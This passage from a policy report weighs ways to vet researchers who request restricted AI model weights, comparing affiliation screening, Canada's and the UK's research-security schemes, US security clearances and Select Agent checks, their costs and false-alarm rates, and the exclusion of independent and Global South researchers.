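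Screeners usually begin by comparing every employer listed in the bylines of the requester's recent papers with the application. Joske's most effective technique was to read the same paper in two languages. One that Hu published shortly after his expulsion listed his employer as the Rocket Force university in the Chinese abstract and as the Xi'an institute in the English one, a discrepancy that a screener who searches only in English would miss.

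An unexpected employer listed on a paper can have an innocent explanation, such as a former job, a visiting post or another scientist with the same name. Romanised Chinese names are especially easy to confuse, because many different names look identical when written without Chinese characters.

A researcher's subject can also be a clue. Lill (2023), in *Chinese Military Civil Fusion*, describes a Chinese scholar at RSLab, an Italian laboratory, whose papers on finding small targets in infrared images listed military uses such as precision guidance. His later work and affiliations suggested that he went on to study similar topics at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. The affiliation is much stronger evidence than the papers, because civilian engineers also mention defence uses to explain why their work matters. But a gatekeeper vetting him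 while he was in Italy might have had only the papers.

Funding acknowledgements can reveal a sponsor that the requester didn't declare. They can also mislead, because a joint paper often lists all the authors' grants together. Joske found a paper by University of Manchester scientists and a visiting PLA student that acknowledged grants from the US Air Force and Navy. The screener should therefore ask which author held which grant.

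For a company or private institute, the screener can check a company register for the formation date, directors, address and any accounts. An institute registered at a mail-forwarding address three weeks before it applied deserves questions, although a genuine start-up can look the same. Ownership records help the screener trace the shares to a person or government. The UK publishes the names of people who control its companies, but some other countries keep them private, and an owner can hold shares through a nominee. Public universities and state laboratories may not appear in a company register.

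Several of the scientists in Joske's report had LinkedIn profiles that named their cover institutes, so a screener should give such profiles little weight.

Screeners can check an institution's name against published lists. Canada's list of "named research organisations" covers universities, institutes and laboratories with military or state-security connections in China, Iran and Russia, according to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*. ASPI's tracker grades Chinese universities by their links to defence and security. These lists are quick to search, but a cover name will produce no match unless somebody has recorded it as an alias, and the Government of Canada warns that organisations missing from its list may still present risks. The lists also describe institutions, not individuals, and a large listed university may employ thousands of people who have never done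 military work.

### Canada's two lists

Canada uses its list to decide who can receive federal research money. The policy covers funding opportunities launched since May 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*, a grant is ineligible only if the project aims to advance a technology on a separate list of sensitive fields and someone on the team is affiliated with a named organisation or receives money or other support from one.

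Researchers must attest to their own affiliations, as must anyone who joins the project later. The University of British Columbia (UBC, 2025) tells its staff that anyone with an active tie must end it before taking part.

The rule is predictable, because researchers can read both lists before they apply, and it gives them a way to qualify. But someone hiding a tie can sign a false statement, so the funder still has to search for evidence. A funder can stop paying a researcher who rejoins a named organisation mid-project, but a gatekeeper has no similar remedy once the researcher has the weights, so it would have to ask about recent and planned posts as well as current ones.

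The Government of Canada promised to publish results for the policy's first year in its 2024–25 annual report. As of July 2026, the latest report it listed was for 2023–24, so there are no official figures on refusals or delays.

University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* reports that 3.2 per cent of applications went to a deeper security review in the 2021–2023 pilot of Canada's older guidelines on research partnerships with companies. Reviewers judged that 68 per cent of those, or about 2.2 per cent of all applications, carried risks that could not be adequately reduced. The *Update* also reports only four rejections by mid-2025 and attributes the low number to better compliance.

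Another explanation is that researchers stopped proposing work that might look risky. The same update says that some researchers, especially those early in their careers, were avoiding international collaborations or student hires because they misunderstood the rules. UBC's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report* likewise describes researchers who wrongly assumed that any partnership with a named organisation would be ineligible. The Government of Canada had found that the guidelines did not unduly affect the grant programme's success rate during the pilot, but that rate does not count researchers who never applied.

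### The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

The UK examines individuals instead. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), foreign students and researchers in certain sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. The scheme exempts citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. An American in Lieber's position would therefore not have needed a certificate.

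In 2025 the UK Government approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or 4.5 per cent of those decided. It refused 346 researchers (7.3 per cent) and 997 students (4.0 per cent). The Guardian (2023) obtained figures showing 13 refusals in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. Applications also rose, from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, and since 2021 the scheme has covered researchers as well as students, so the increase in refusals doesn't measure growth in hidden ties.

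The figures also don't show how many refusals were correct. In UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister declined to break decisions down by nationality because the scheme is meant to treat all countries alike. The Henry Jackson Society, a think tank that wants stricter screening, complains that the form has no question about military ties. Adding one would distinguish applicants who hid such ties from those who were never asked about them, though dishonest applicants would still not admit to them.

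Few applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) are delayed. UK Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) records 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, of which 670 (2 per cent) took longer than the standard 30 working days. But in a January 2026 debate (UK Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*), Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described waits of up to six months. She said that a tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates affected.

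One of Chamberlain's constituents, a Syrian academic, missed his father's funeral while he waited to renew his visa, even though his security check finished within the standard time. He had no way to ask for his case to be expedited, because the scheme had only a single public email address. When Chamberlain telephoned the Foreign Office, staff wrongly told her that another department ran the scheme. A gatekeeper could easily avoid this problem by giving each applicant a case number and a person to contact.

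| | Canada's affiliation policy | UK's ATAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone on a federally funded project in a sensitive field | Foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects, except exempt nationalities |
| How it works | Self-declaration against a public list | Case-by-case government check |
| Decisions in 2025 | No figures yet | 29,713 |
| Refusals in 2025 | No figures yet | 1,343 |
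| Delays | No figures yet | 2% beyond 30 working days, to mid-November |

A private gatekeeper of restricted weights lacks a government's intelligence sources, so it would find Canada's public criteria easier to copy than ATAS. It should ask applicants of every nationality the same questions.

### Nine correct flags and 150 wrong ones

Hidden ties are probably rare among people who request weights, so even an accurate screen will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 5,000 applicants have a hidden tie. A screen that catches 90 per cent of hidden ties will flag nine of the ten, but if it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 4,990 applicants, that adds about 150 people.

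| Group | People | With a hidden tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Flagged | 159 | 9 | 5.7% |
| Not flagged | 4,841 | 1 | 0.02% |

A reviewer who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 94 per cent of the time. For half the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.18 per cent of applicants, which is hard with ambiguous evidence such as an old byline.

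The screen is still useful for very dangerous models. In the earlier example of such a model, the gatekeeper could tolerate a 0.1 per cent chance that a requester was hostile. If every hidden tie meant hostility, the risk across all applicants would exceed that limit, but the risk among those the screen didn't flag would be well below it. The risk among flagged applicants would be far above it, so the gatekeeper should not release the weights to any of them until somebody has resolved the doubt about that applicant. For a model where the gatekeeper could tolerate a 10 per cent risk, it could approve even the flagged applicants and would have little reason to run the screen.

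A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer shows each flagged person the evidence, asks for an explanation and checks the answer. If this clears 95 per cent of the innocent people and one of the nine people with hidden ties, about eight people with hidden ties and seven or eight innocent people would still be refused. Roughly half of the final refusals would therefore be mistakes.

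The mistakes would also fall unevenly, because the lists cover only China, Iran and Russia. If 1,000 of the applicants had studied or worked in those countries and received nearly all the wrongful flags, the screen would wrongly flag about 15 per cent of them.

### The case for screening

Supporters of screening accept some wrongful refusals because they think a wrongful approval cannot be undone. The minister Seema Malhotra defended ATAS in the UK Parliament by saying that "once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered." She described it as national security vetting designed to stop well-intentioned research from helping someone build weapons.

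Joske argues that the usual benefits of scientific exchange are mostly missing when the visitor works for China's military, the PLA. Host countries don't gain lasting talent. The PLA claims that all the scientists its main technical university sent abroad in the years before 2013 came home on time. The visits also do little to build understanding between armed forces, since the scientists rarely meet their military counterparts. Specialists at that university advise its students to choose a host whose research continues their work in China. A scientist who hides his employer also prevents his hosts from deciding what he should be allowed to see.

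These arguments apply strongly to weights that would give a foreign military something it could not get elsewhere. They also support looking at what a person's employer does, which is different from suspecting everyone born in a particular country. Joske himself warns that failing to separate military collaboration from other collaboration could taint all research ties with China.

### Wrongful suspicion under the China Initiative

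The China Initiative shows the risk of treating undeclared ties as signs of espionage. The US Department of Justice started the programme in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but many of its cases against academics concerned what they had left off grant forms. MIT Technology Review, which compiled a database of the cases in 2021, found that nearly 90 per cent of the roughly 150 people charged were of Chinese heritage.

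Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 for allegedly concealing Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not been required to disclose the affiliations. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The university later reinstated him.

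Both cases depended partly on what a form had asked for. A gatekeeper should therefore state exactly which posts, grants and honorary titles applicants must disclose, and for which years. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an applicant left something out by mistake or to deceive.

The harm extended to people who had not been charged. In a study published in PNAS in 2023, Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent were avoiding new applications. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and the survey could not separate the effects of the initiative from those of other investigations or of hostility during the pandemic.

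A 2021 survey by Lee and Li of the University of Arizona, with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, covered scientists of Chinese descent and other scientists. About 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12 per cent of the others. General distrust of government among academics does not easily explain a difference that large.

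The Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but acknowledged a harmful perception that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Refusing a download does far less damage than an arrest, but a gatekeeper that tells a university it suspects a staff member could start an inquiry the gatekeeper can't control. The gatekeeper should put its evidence to the requester first, and give the university only the facts needed to confirm the requester's post. It should also keep unresolved flags out of any list it shares with other gatekeepers.

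### Cost per applicant

The costs given here are estimates because public budgets for research security don't show what a check costs. Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* reports C$12.6 million over five years for a federal centre and its six advisers, and the University of Calgary's *Progress on UCalgary Research Security Project Objectives* lists an award of about C$1.26 million for 2024–25. Both sums pay for advice and training as well as checks.

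Software can compare names with public lists for almost nothing. Having a reviewer spend ten minutes looking through an applicant's bylines and acknowledgements costs about $6.70 at $40 an hour, or roughly $33,000 for 5,000 applicants. A flagged case might take three hours for someone who reads the relevant language and understands the research. At $60 an hour, that is $180 per case, or about $29,000 for the 159 people flagged in the example.

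The total is about $62,000, or $12.40 per applicant and nearly $7,000 for each of the nine hidden ties the screen flags. Giving all 5,000 people the three-hour review would cost $900,000. Doing so might find the tenth tie, but even an experienced analyst depends on what people have published, whereas a government investigator can question former colleagues and examine financial records.

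## Background investigations and security clearances

US government investigators can question an applicant's neighbours and former employers, search police and intelligence files, and check the applicant's statements against what they find. A private organisation deciding who gets restricted weights can do little of this. A government investigation would mainly add evidence about crime, debt, foreign ties and honesty, which is relevant to whether an applicant might misuse a model or pass it on.

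A security clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the background investigations. It also makes 85 per cent of clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

### How an investigation works

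Applicants for national security posts usually start with the SF-86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages that covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests and drug use. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime, so a scientist who deliberately leaves out a second employer risks prosecution. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) began introducing a simpler form in April.

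Investigators then check the answers against criminal, credit and other records. For a Secret clearance, they might not interview anyone unless something needs explaining. For Top Secret, they interview the applicant and people who know them, including some the applicant did not suggest. *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article by a former intelligence official in Homeland Security Newswire, lists employers, neighbours, friends and family among the people investigators may question. The CIA also gives its applicants a polygraph test.

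Next, an adjudicator judges the results against 13 published guidelines, which have applied across the government since 2017. These cover subjects such as foreign influence, finances, personal conduct, drug use and outside activities. An unpaid debt doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, because the adjudicator also considers how it arose and whether the person is repaying it. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse clearance. The government therefore turns away more suitable people to reduce the number of unsuitable people it clears.

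Checks continue after approval. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but at the end of June 2026 DCSA retired those reinvestigations, with limited exceptions, in favour of continuous vetting. Automated searches look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs, and staff follow up the alerts that matter. The number of cases waiting for follow-up on an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have complained of having no reliable timeline for resolving alerts.

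Continuous vetting would be less useful to a gatekeeper than to an employer, because an alert that arrives after a researcher has downloaded a model comes too late to protect that model. The searches cover the researcher's arrests and finances, so they would not show what the researcher did with the weights.

### Price and waiting time

DCSA (2025) set the prices that took effect on 1 October 2026. The table uses DCSA's rates for the defence department, which include the cost of the final decision. The waiting times are the averages that ClearanceJobs reports for defence contractors' staff.

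| Clearance | Price per person | 1,000 people | 5,000 people | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $735 | $735,000 | $3.7 million | 197 days |
| Top Secret | $6,240 | $6.2 million | $31.2 million | 243 days |

Other agencies pay $455 and $5,890 but have to make the decision themselves. Continuous vetting costs the defence department another $94.80 per person a year, or $474,000 for 5,000 people.

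A Top Secret clearance costs much more, mainly because of the fieldwork. DCSA charges an agency $424 for a single interview with someone who knows the applicant.

The Secret price also understates the likely cost of vetting researchers, many of whom have lived or worked abroad. DCSA charges an extra $990 for overseas enquiries, $1,056 for a fuller interview with the applicant, and $74 for a separate review of foreign risk. A Secret case with all three costs $2,855. If half of 5,000 applicants needed all three, the total bill would rise from $3.7 million to about $9 million.

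Deciding whether to grant a clearance takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would not remove most of the delay. In the average Top Secret case, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision another 126. For Secret cases, the averages are 59 and 117 days. The Performance Accountability Council reports shorter totals for the whole government, 148 days for high-risk cases and 85 for moderate-risk ones in early 2026, but these leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

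There is reason to be cautious about all these times. GAO found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, so the recent improvement may not last. *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on a recruitment blog, reports that GAO also found errors in 36 of the 42 official timeliness statistics it sampled.

DCSA works on many cases at once, so waits would not grow in proportion to the number of requesters. It had at least 121,000 investigations pending in the spring of 2026. Another 1,000 would add less than 1 per cent to that number, and 5,000 would add about 4 per cent. But even at the current speed, a researcher with a one-year grant would spend two thirds of it waiting for a Top Secret clearance.

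About 80 per cent of government workers start before their full investigation is complete, on a preliminary determination. This is a provisional approval based on fingerprints, a clean form and the most informative record checks. In the latest quarter it took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. An agency can accept the risk because it can limit what a new employee sees and remove them if the full investigation finds a problem. A gatekeeper could open an API account after a similar preliminary check, but it should withhold the weights until the full investigation is complete.

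### Citizens with a sponsor

A private gatekeeper can't pay DCSA to investigate its requesters, because DCSA's customers are government agencies, which order investigations under agreements with it. Individuals can't apply for a clearance themselves either. An agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor them for work that requires one.

A company also can't nominate itself to handle classified information, as National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that it needs the information for a specific contract. A developer's weights are not normally classified, so a researcher's wish to download them would not meet this test. To vet these researchers, the government would have to classify the model, hire them for classified work, or create a new kind of check.

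A 1995 executive order limits eligibility for security clearances to US citizens. Agencies can grant non-citizens with rare expertise limited access for a specific programme, up to the Secret level, but they do so sparingly. Requiring a US clearance for access to model weights would therefore exclude most foreign doctoral students and staff at American universities, along with nearly everyone abroad. Other governments run their own clearances, but these also depend on a sponsor, and a US developer has no right to see the results.

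People who already hold a clearance, such as staff at national laboratories and defence contractors, would be the easiest to admit. Within the defence department, accepting an existing clearance when someone changes organisation takes about two days. More than four million people hold clearances, according to GAO testimony in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, but few of them study the internals of AI models.

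### The Select Agent check for people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States uses a lighter check for scientists who work with anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls "select agents". Nobody may access them without a security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* defines as an electronic records check by the FBI. The assessment doesn't include interviews with neighbours or colleagues.

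The laboratory has to start the process, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out:

1. The laboratory's responsible official, who answers for its compliance, adds the scientist to its registration with the government.
2. The government issues an identifying number for that scientist.
3. The scientist fills in an FBI form, and the official reviews and signs it.
4. The laboratory sends the form and two sets of fingerprints to the FBI.
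5. The FBI searches its records and reports the result to the health or agriculture agency in charge, which grants or refuses access.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists what analysts search: criminal, immigration, military and some mental health records, terrorism watchlists, Canadian police data and the FBI's own classified files. They check the results against the disqualifying facts Congress has written into law. These include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and being in the country illegally. The law also disqualifies anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power.

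No private gatekeeper can check that last category. A search of bylines might miss a scientist who secretly works for a foreign state, while the FBI may already have a file on him. A check of FBI files would still miss a scientist whom nobody suspects.

Foreign nationals can pass the check only if they are physically in the United States with a valid visa or permanent residence. Citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism need permanent residence. The check is therefore open to most foreign researchers at American universities, but not to researchers who stay abroad.

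By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found that the law barred 500 people, or 0.56 per cent. The Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 active assessments at 230 registered organisations in 2024. It refused 18 people that year and 17 in 2023 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024). An approval lasts up to three years, so if roughly a third of the active assessments were decided in 2024, the 18 refusals would be about 0.6 per cent of them, close to the long-run rate.

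A low refusal rate could mean that laboratories rarely propose unsuitable people, that unsuitable people don't apply, or that a records check can't identify them. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither the FBI's overview nor the annual figures state how long an assessment takes, so a gatekeeper would have to ask the FBI how much time to allow.

The FBI keeps checking people after they are approved, and receives a notice if one is arrested. At the time of its overview, it was monitoring more than 10,000 people this way. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous group of pathogens must also run their own suitability programmes, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Supervisors assess staff before they get access and watch for worrying changes in behaviour afterwards.

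This process suits restricted weights better than a full clearance because the FBI already uses it to screen thousands of people, including foreigners, against fixed criteria that applicants can read in advance. It also combines a government search with the judgment of a laboratory that knows the person.

An AI developer could not adopt the FBI's check alone. The FBI searches these records because Congress told it to, and no equivalent law covers model weights. The cost would probably be moderate. DCSA charges agencies $140 for a National Agency Check, a set of record searches without interviews. At that price, checking 5,000 people would cost $700,000, but this is only a rough guide because the FBI's search is different.

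### Cleared people who betrayed their trust

Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. By early 2022 he was sharing classified information with a gaming group on Discord, a chat service, and he later posted photographs of documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

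He received his clearance despite earlier warning signs. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about weapons and violence, and local police then refused him a firearms permit. At work, supervisors twice warned him in autumn 2022 about his handling of intelligence, and a colleague saw him viewing material unrelated to his job again in early 2023. His colleagues had the best chance to stop him, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit had deliberately not reported all they knew.

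Background checks can miss a spy who isn't motivated by money. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuban intelligence when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied for about 16 years while becoming the agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She acted mainly out of conviction, so investigators had no debts or unexplained wealth to find. A requester who believes that everyone should have a model's weights could also have finances that raise no suspicion.

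Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with money problems, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, more than 20 years after he joined the agency. His first background investigation could not have found a plan to spy, because he had not yet thought of one. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying.

Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax at a US Army laboratory, also passed such checks. The FBI concluded that he sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts reported that Ivins had a psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from a clearance when he was hired, if the army had known about it.

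### How well investigations predict betrayal

These cases show that the process sometimes fails, but not how often. Katherine Herbig, a researcher at a defence department centre that studies personnel security, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. That is very few compared with the millions who held clearances in those years. But the count includes only people who were found out, and most clearance holders would have kept their secrets without any investigation.

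The investigation's own contribution is hard to measure because the government refuses the applicants it considers risky, so nobody learns whether they would have betrayed secrets. A fair test would require clearing some of them anyway and waiting twenty years to see whether they did, which no agency would do.

The closest thing to an estimate of how well screening detects spies concerns the polygraph. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than it thought real polygraphs were likely to be. The test would flag about 1,600 innocent people if examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, and would miss eight spies if they set it to flag only about 40 innocent people. A background investigation draws on much more evidence than a polygraph, but spies are just as rare among the people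 it examines.

Background investigations probably stop some people who are vulnerable to bribery or blackmail, expose some hidden foreign ties, and deter people who have something to hide.

### RAND's advice on securing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known guidance on protecting model weights, puts less emphasis on background checks than on reducing the number of people with access. The report, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examines how attackers could steal weights from a developer and proposes five levels of security. The third level is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

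They advise developers to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. They also consider attacks that use bribery or blackmail, and a background check may not protect against a state capable of either.

A restricted release goes against this advice however well the gatekeeper vets people, because every approved download adds another copy of the weights, another computer system and at least one more person with access. Nevo and colleagues wrote about theft from developers and did not propose rules for outside researchers. But a developer that follows their advice internally and then sends the same weights to 200 universities gains little, because a thief can steal them from whichever university protects them least.

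Later policies have not settled how to vet people. The security standard that Anthropic applied to its more capable models from May 2025 did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders, such as employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told agencies to help developers guard against insider threats, but the plan set no standard for vetting staff or outside researchers.

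### Thirty people or five thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who holds the weights has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them, and that a Top Secret clearance halves that chance.

| People with the weights | Chance of at least one leak, no clearance | Chance with clearance | Price of clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 1.5% | $187,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | $6.2 million |
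| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | $31.2 million |

Clearing thirty people usefully reduces the gatekeeper's risk for less than the cost of one more security engineer. Clearing 5,000 costs $31 million, and the gatekeeper should still expect a leak. Refusing most requests for the weights and offering API access instead would reduce the risk far more than clearing everyone.

Limiting access to a small number of researchers also makes it possible to copy the rest of the clearance system. The government gives cleared analysts access only to what their jobs require, in guarded rooms and on monitored computers, and it can prosecute people who leak. Thirty researchers could work with a dangerous model in one or two secure facilities, alongside colleagues who know what to report. Thousands of researchers with copies on university servers would have clearances without that supervision, and even supervision did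 not stop Teixeira from leaking.

The strongest objection to clearing only a small group is that it might exclude the most qualified researchers. If only cleared US citizens can study the most dangerous models, many of the leading experts in interpretability will be unable to take part, and flaws they would have noticed may be missed. A developer could reduce this loss by letting uncleared specialists design experiments on a safer model and having cleared staff run them on the dangerous one. This would be slow and frustrating for the specialists, who would see only the results cleared staff were allowed to share.

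## Independent and Global South researchers

US law keeps most foreign researchers from getting a security clearance. Lighter checks also exclude qualified people, usually unintentionally. Independent researchers fail these checks because they have no employer. Researchers in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) often fail because a gatekeeper abroad doesn't recognise their employer.

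According to Carter and Butchello, measures of legitimacy are often biased against people at newer, poorer or unconventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user. These are expert opinions, and few reliable figures exist on how many people each check excludes.

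### Who fails each check

A lecturer may use Gmail for all her work because her university's mail server keeps failing. A form that accepts only institutional addresses will reject her, even if her university appears in the national register. Good figures on how many academics are in her position are hard to find, so a gatekeeper should collect its own. It could count the requests from free addresses and have a reviewer investigate a sample.

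Federated login works only where universities have joined a federation. A federation usually serves one country, and eduGAIN links only 83 federations, so more than half of the world's countries probably have none in eduGAIN. Each university also has to run a login server, so some researchers in member countries still can't use federated login.

Publication databases leave out most African journals. In a 2023 comparison of these databases, Asubiaro and Onaolapo identified 2,229 active journals published in Africa. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science covered 174 (7.8 per cent) and 166 (7.4 per cent) of them, while Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, covered 1,017 (45.6 per cent). A gatekeeper that searches Crossref will therefore find many more African papers but have to judge their quality itself. The missing journals matter most for requests for biological models,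 because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences.

A university has to join ORCID, and normally pay, before it can confirm on a researcher's ORCID record that they work there. The number of people in a country with an ORCID iD would therefore overstate how many could pass a rule that counts only confirmed entries.

The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, many of them children in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Few of them are likely to be AI researchers, who have normally needed identification to enrol at a university or take a job. A more likely case is a refugee scientist whose passport has expired and who is afraid to visit the embassy that could renew it. OpenAI would exclude her because it requires unexpired documents.

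Other researchers have valid documents that the software handles badly. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun told OpenAI's developer forum that a Chinese-language identity document had failed to match an account in English. The user changed the account to match the English name on a passport, but couldn't try again because the verification page had locked. This is one person's diagnosis of one failure. Verification companies often advertise how many countries' documents they accept, but that number doesn't show how often they reject genuine documents from each country.

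Vouching excludes people who have no colleague in the gatekeeper's network. A researcher in Kampala may work closely with ten others in East Africa, none of whom the gatekeeper knows.

Requiring several checks makes the exclusion worse. If a researcher at a famous university has a 98 per cent chance of passing each of four independent checks, and an equally honest researcher at a small institute has an 80 per cent chance, the first will pass all four about 92 per cent of the time and the second only about 41 per cent. These rates are invented, and real failures tend to occur together, since a university that can't maintain a mail server probably hasn't joined a federation or ORCID either.

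### Scientists afraid to give their names

Some researchers could pass the checks but don't want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said scientists may fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said some foreign scientists might find it difficult to join platforms run by the US government, such as one at a national laboratory.

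A gatekeeper can't give weights to anonymous requesters, because it would have nobody to pursue after a leak. But an independent body in another country could verify requesters and keep their names, giving the gatekeeper only a reference number and the results of the checks. The body would reveal a name if the gatekeeper showed evidence that the person had leaked the model. This would protect researchers from a hostile funder or government that obtained the gatekeeper's records, but not from one that obtained the body's records. The gatekeeper also couldn't check a requester's history itself, so the body would have to do so competently.

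### Whether people without an affiliation need the model

Some gatekeepers may be comfortable excluding independent researchers because they doubt that such people need a dangerous model. Feldman and colleagues make this argument about biological tools that a host runs on its own servers:

1. Most biological design tools have no practical effect until someone tests the designs in a wet laboratory, meaning one that handles chemicals and living material.
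2. Laboratory work requires an institutional affiliation or a formal collaboration.
3. Legitimate users therefore already deal with institutions that approve their work, and one more approval adds little burden.
4. People who have no affiliation and aren't doing cutting-edge biology have little reason to use, on their own, a tool that could design a pandemic pathogen, just as they shouldn't handle live pathogens unsupervised.

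The second premise is convincing for dangerous organisms such as anthrax, which US scientists normally get access to through a registered laboratory. It is less convincing for ordinary biology, because someone with a promising design for a harmless protein can pay a contract laboratory to make and test it. Feldman and colleagues allow for formal collaborations, but a host might not accept the contract laboratory's invoice as proof of a collaboration.

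The first premise leaves out useful work that needs no laboratory. One organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies built a tool that disguises the sequences of pathogens and toxins, to test whether the software that screens DNA orders would miss them. The records of which sequences the software caught could help others improve screening before anyone made a molecule. A capable programmer could do similar work without a university post. However, few gatekeepers would want to give a stranger that particular tool, so the example weakens the claim about need but doesn't show that outsiders should get access.

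If a design is useless without a laboratory, it is useless to an attacker who doesn't have one, so refusing unaffiliated people prevents less harm than it seems to. Feldman and colleagues partly answer this when they explain that screening DNA orders isn't enough, because people can share dangerous designs through other channels or have them made abroad. But honest outsiders can also send their designs to someone with a laboratory, which makes their need for the tool more credible.

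Banks check each customer directly, and nobody needs an employer's endorsement to open an account, so Feldman and colleagues' comparison with banking doesn't support requiring an affiliation. A closer equivalent would be to verify an independent researcher's identity, search the sanctions lists and monitor how they use the tool. Such rules can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, because checking each one cost more than the account was worth.

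Outside biology, most of the argument fails. An independent interpretability researcher can produce a useful, publishable result with the weights, rented computing power and time, without a laboratory. Feldman and colleagues themselves distinguish biological tools from popular language models, which they say a wide range of people can use legitimately. In cybersecurity, someone working alone at home can find and report a serious flaw. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

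But an attacker doesn't need a laboratory to misuse a cyber model either. Because people can use the model without one, an honest outsider's need for it is more credible, but it is also more dangerous in a hostile outsider's hands. A gatekeeper therefore can't decide who gets access by asking only whether unaffiliated people have a use for the weights.

Researchers between jobs pose another difficulty. Suppose a researcher's contract ends in June and her next one starts in October. In July she still has the skills, an unfinished experiment and reviewers' comments to answer, so her need for the model hasn't changed. But she no longer has an employer to supervise her, secure her computer and investigate a complaint.

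That loss of supervision is a better reason to ask for an affiliation than a supposed lack of need, and it applies in every field. It justifies asking that some organisation take responsibility for the weights, but that organisation doesn't have to be the requester's employer.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of cyber access

In August 2026, some individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lost their access. OpenAI had announced the Daybreak Blue and Red tiers on 10 August and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), planned to strengthen the controls that stop unauthorised people from joining.

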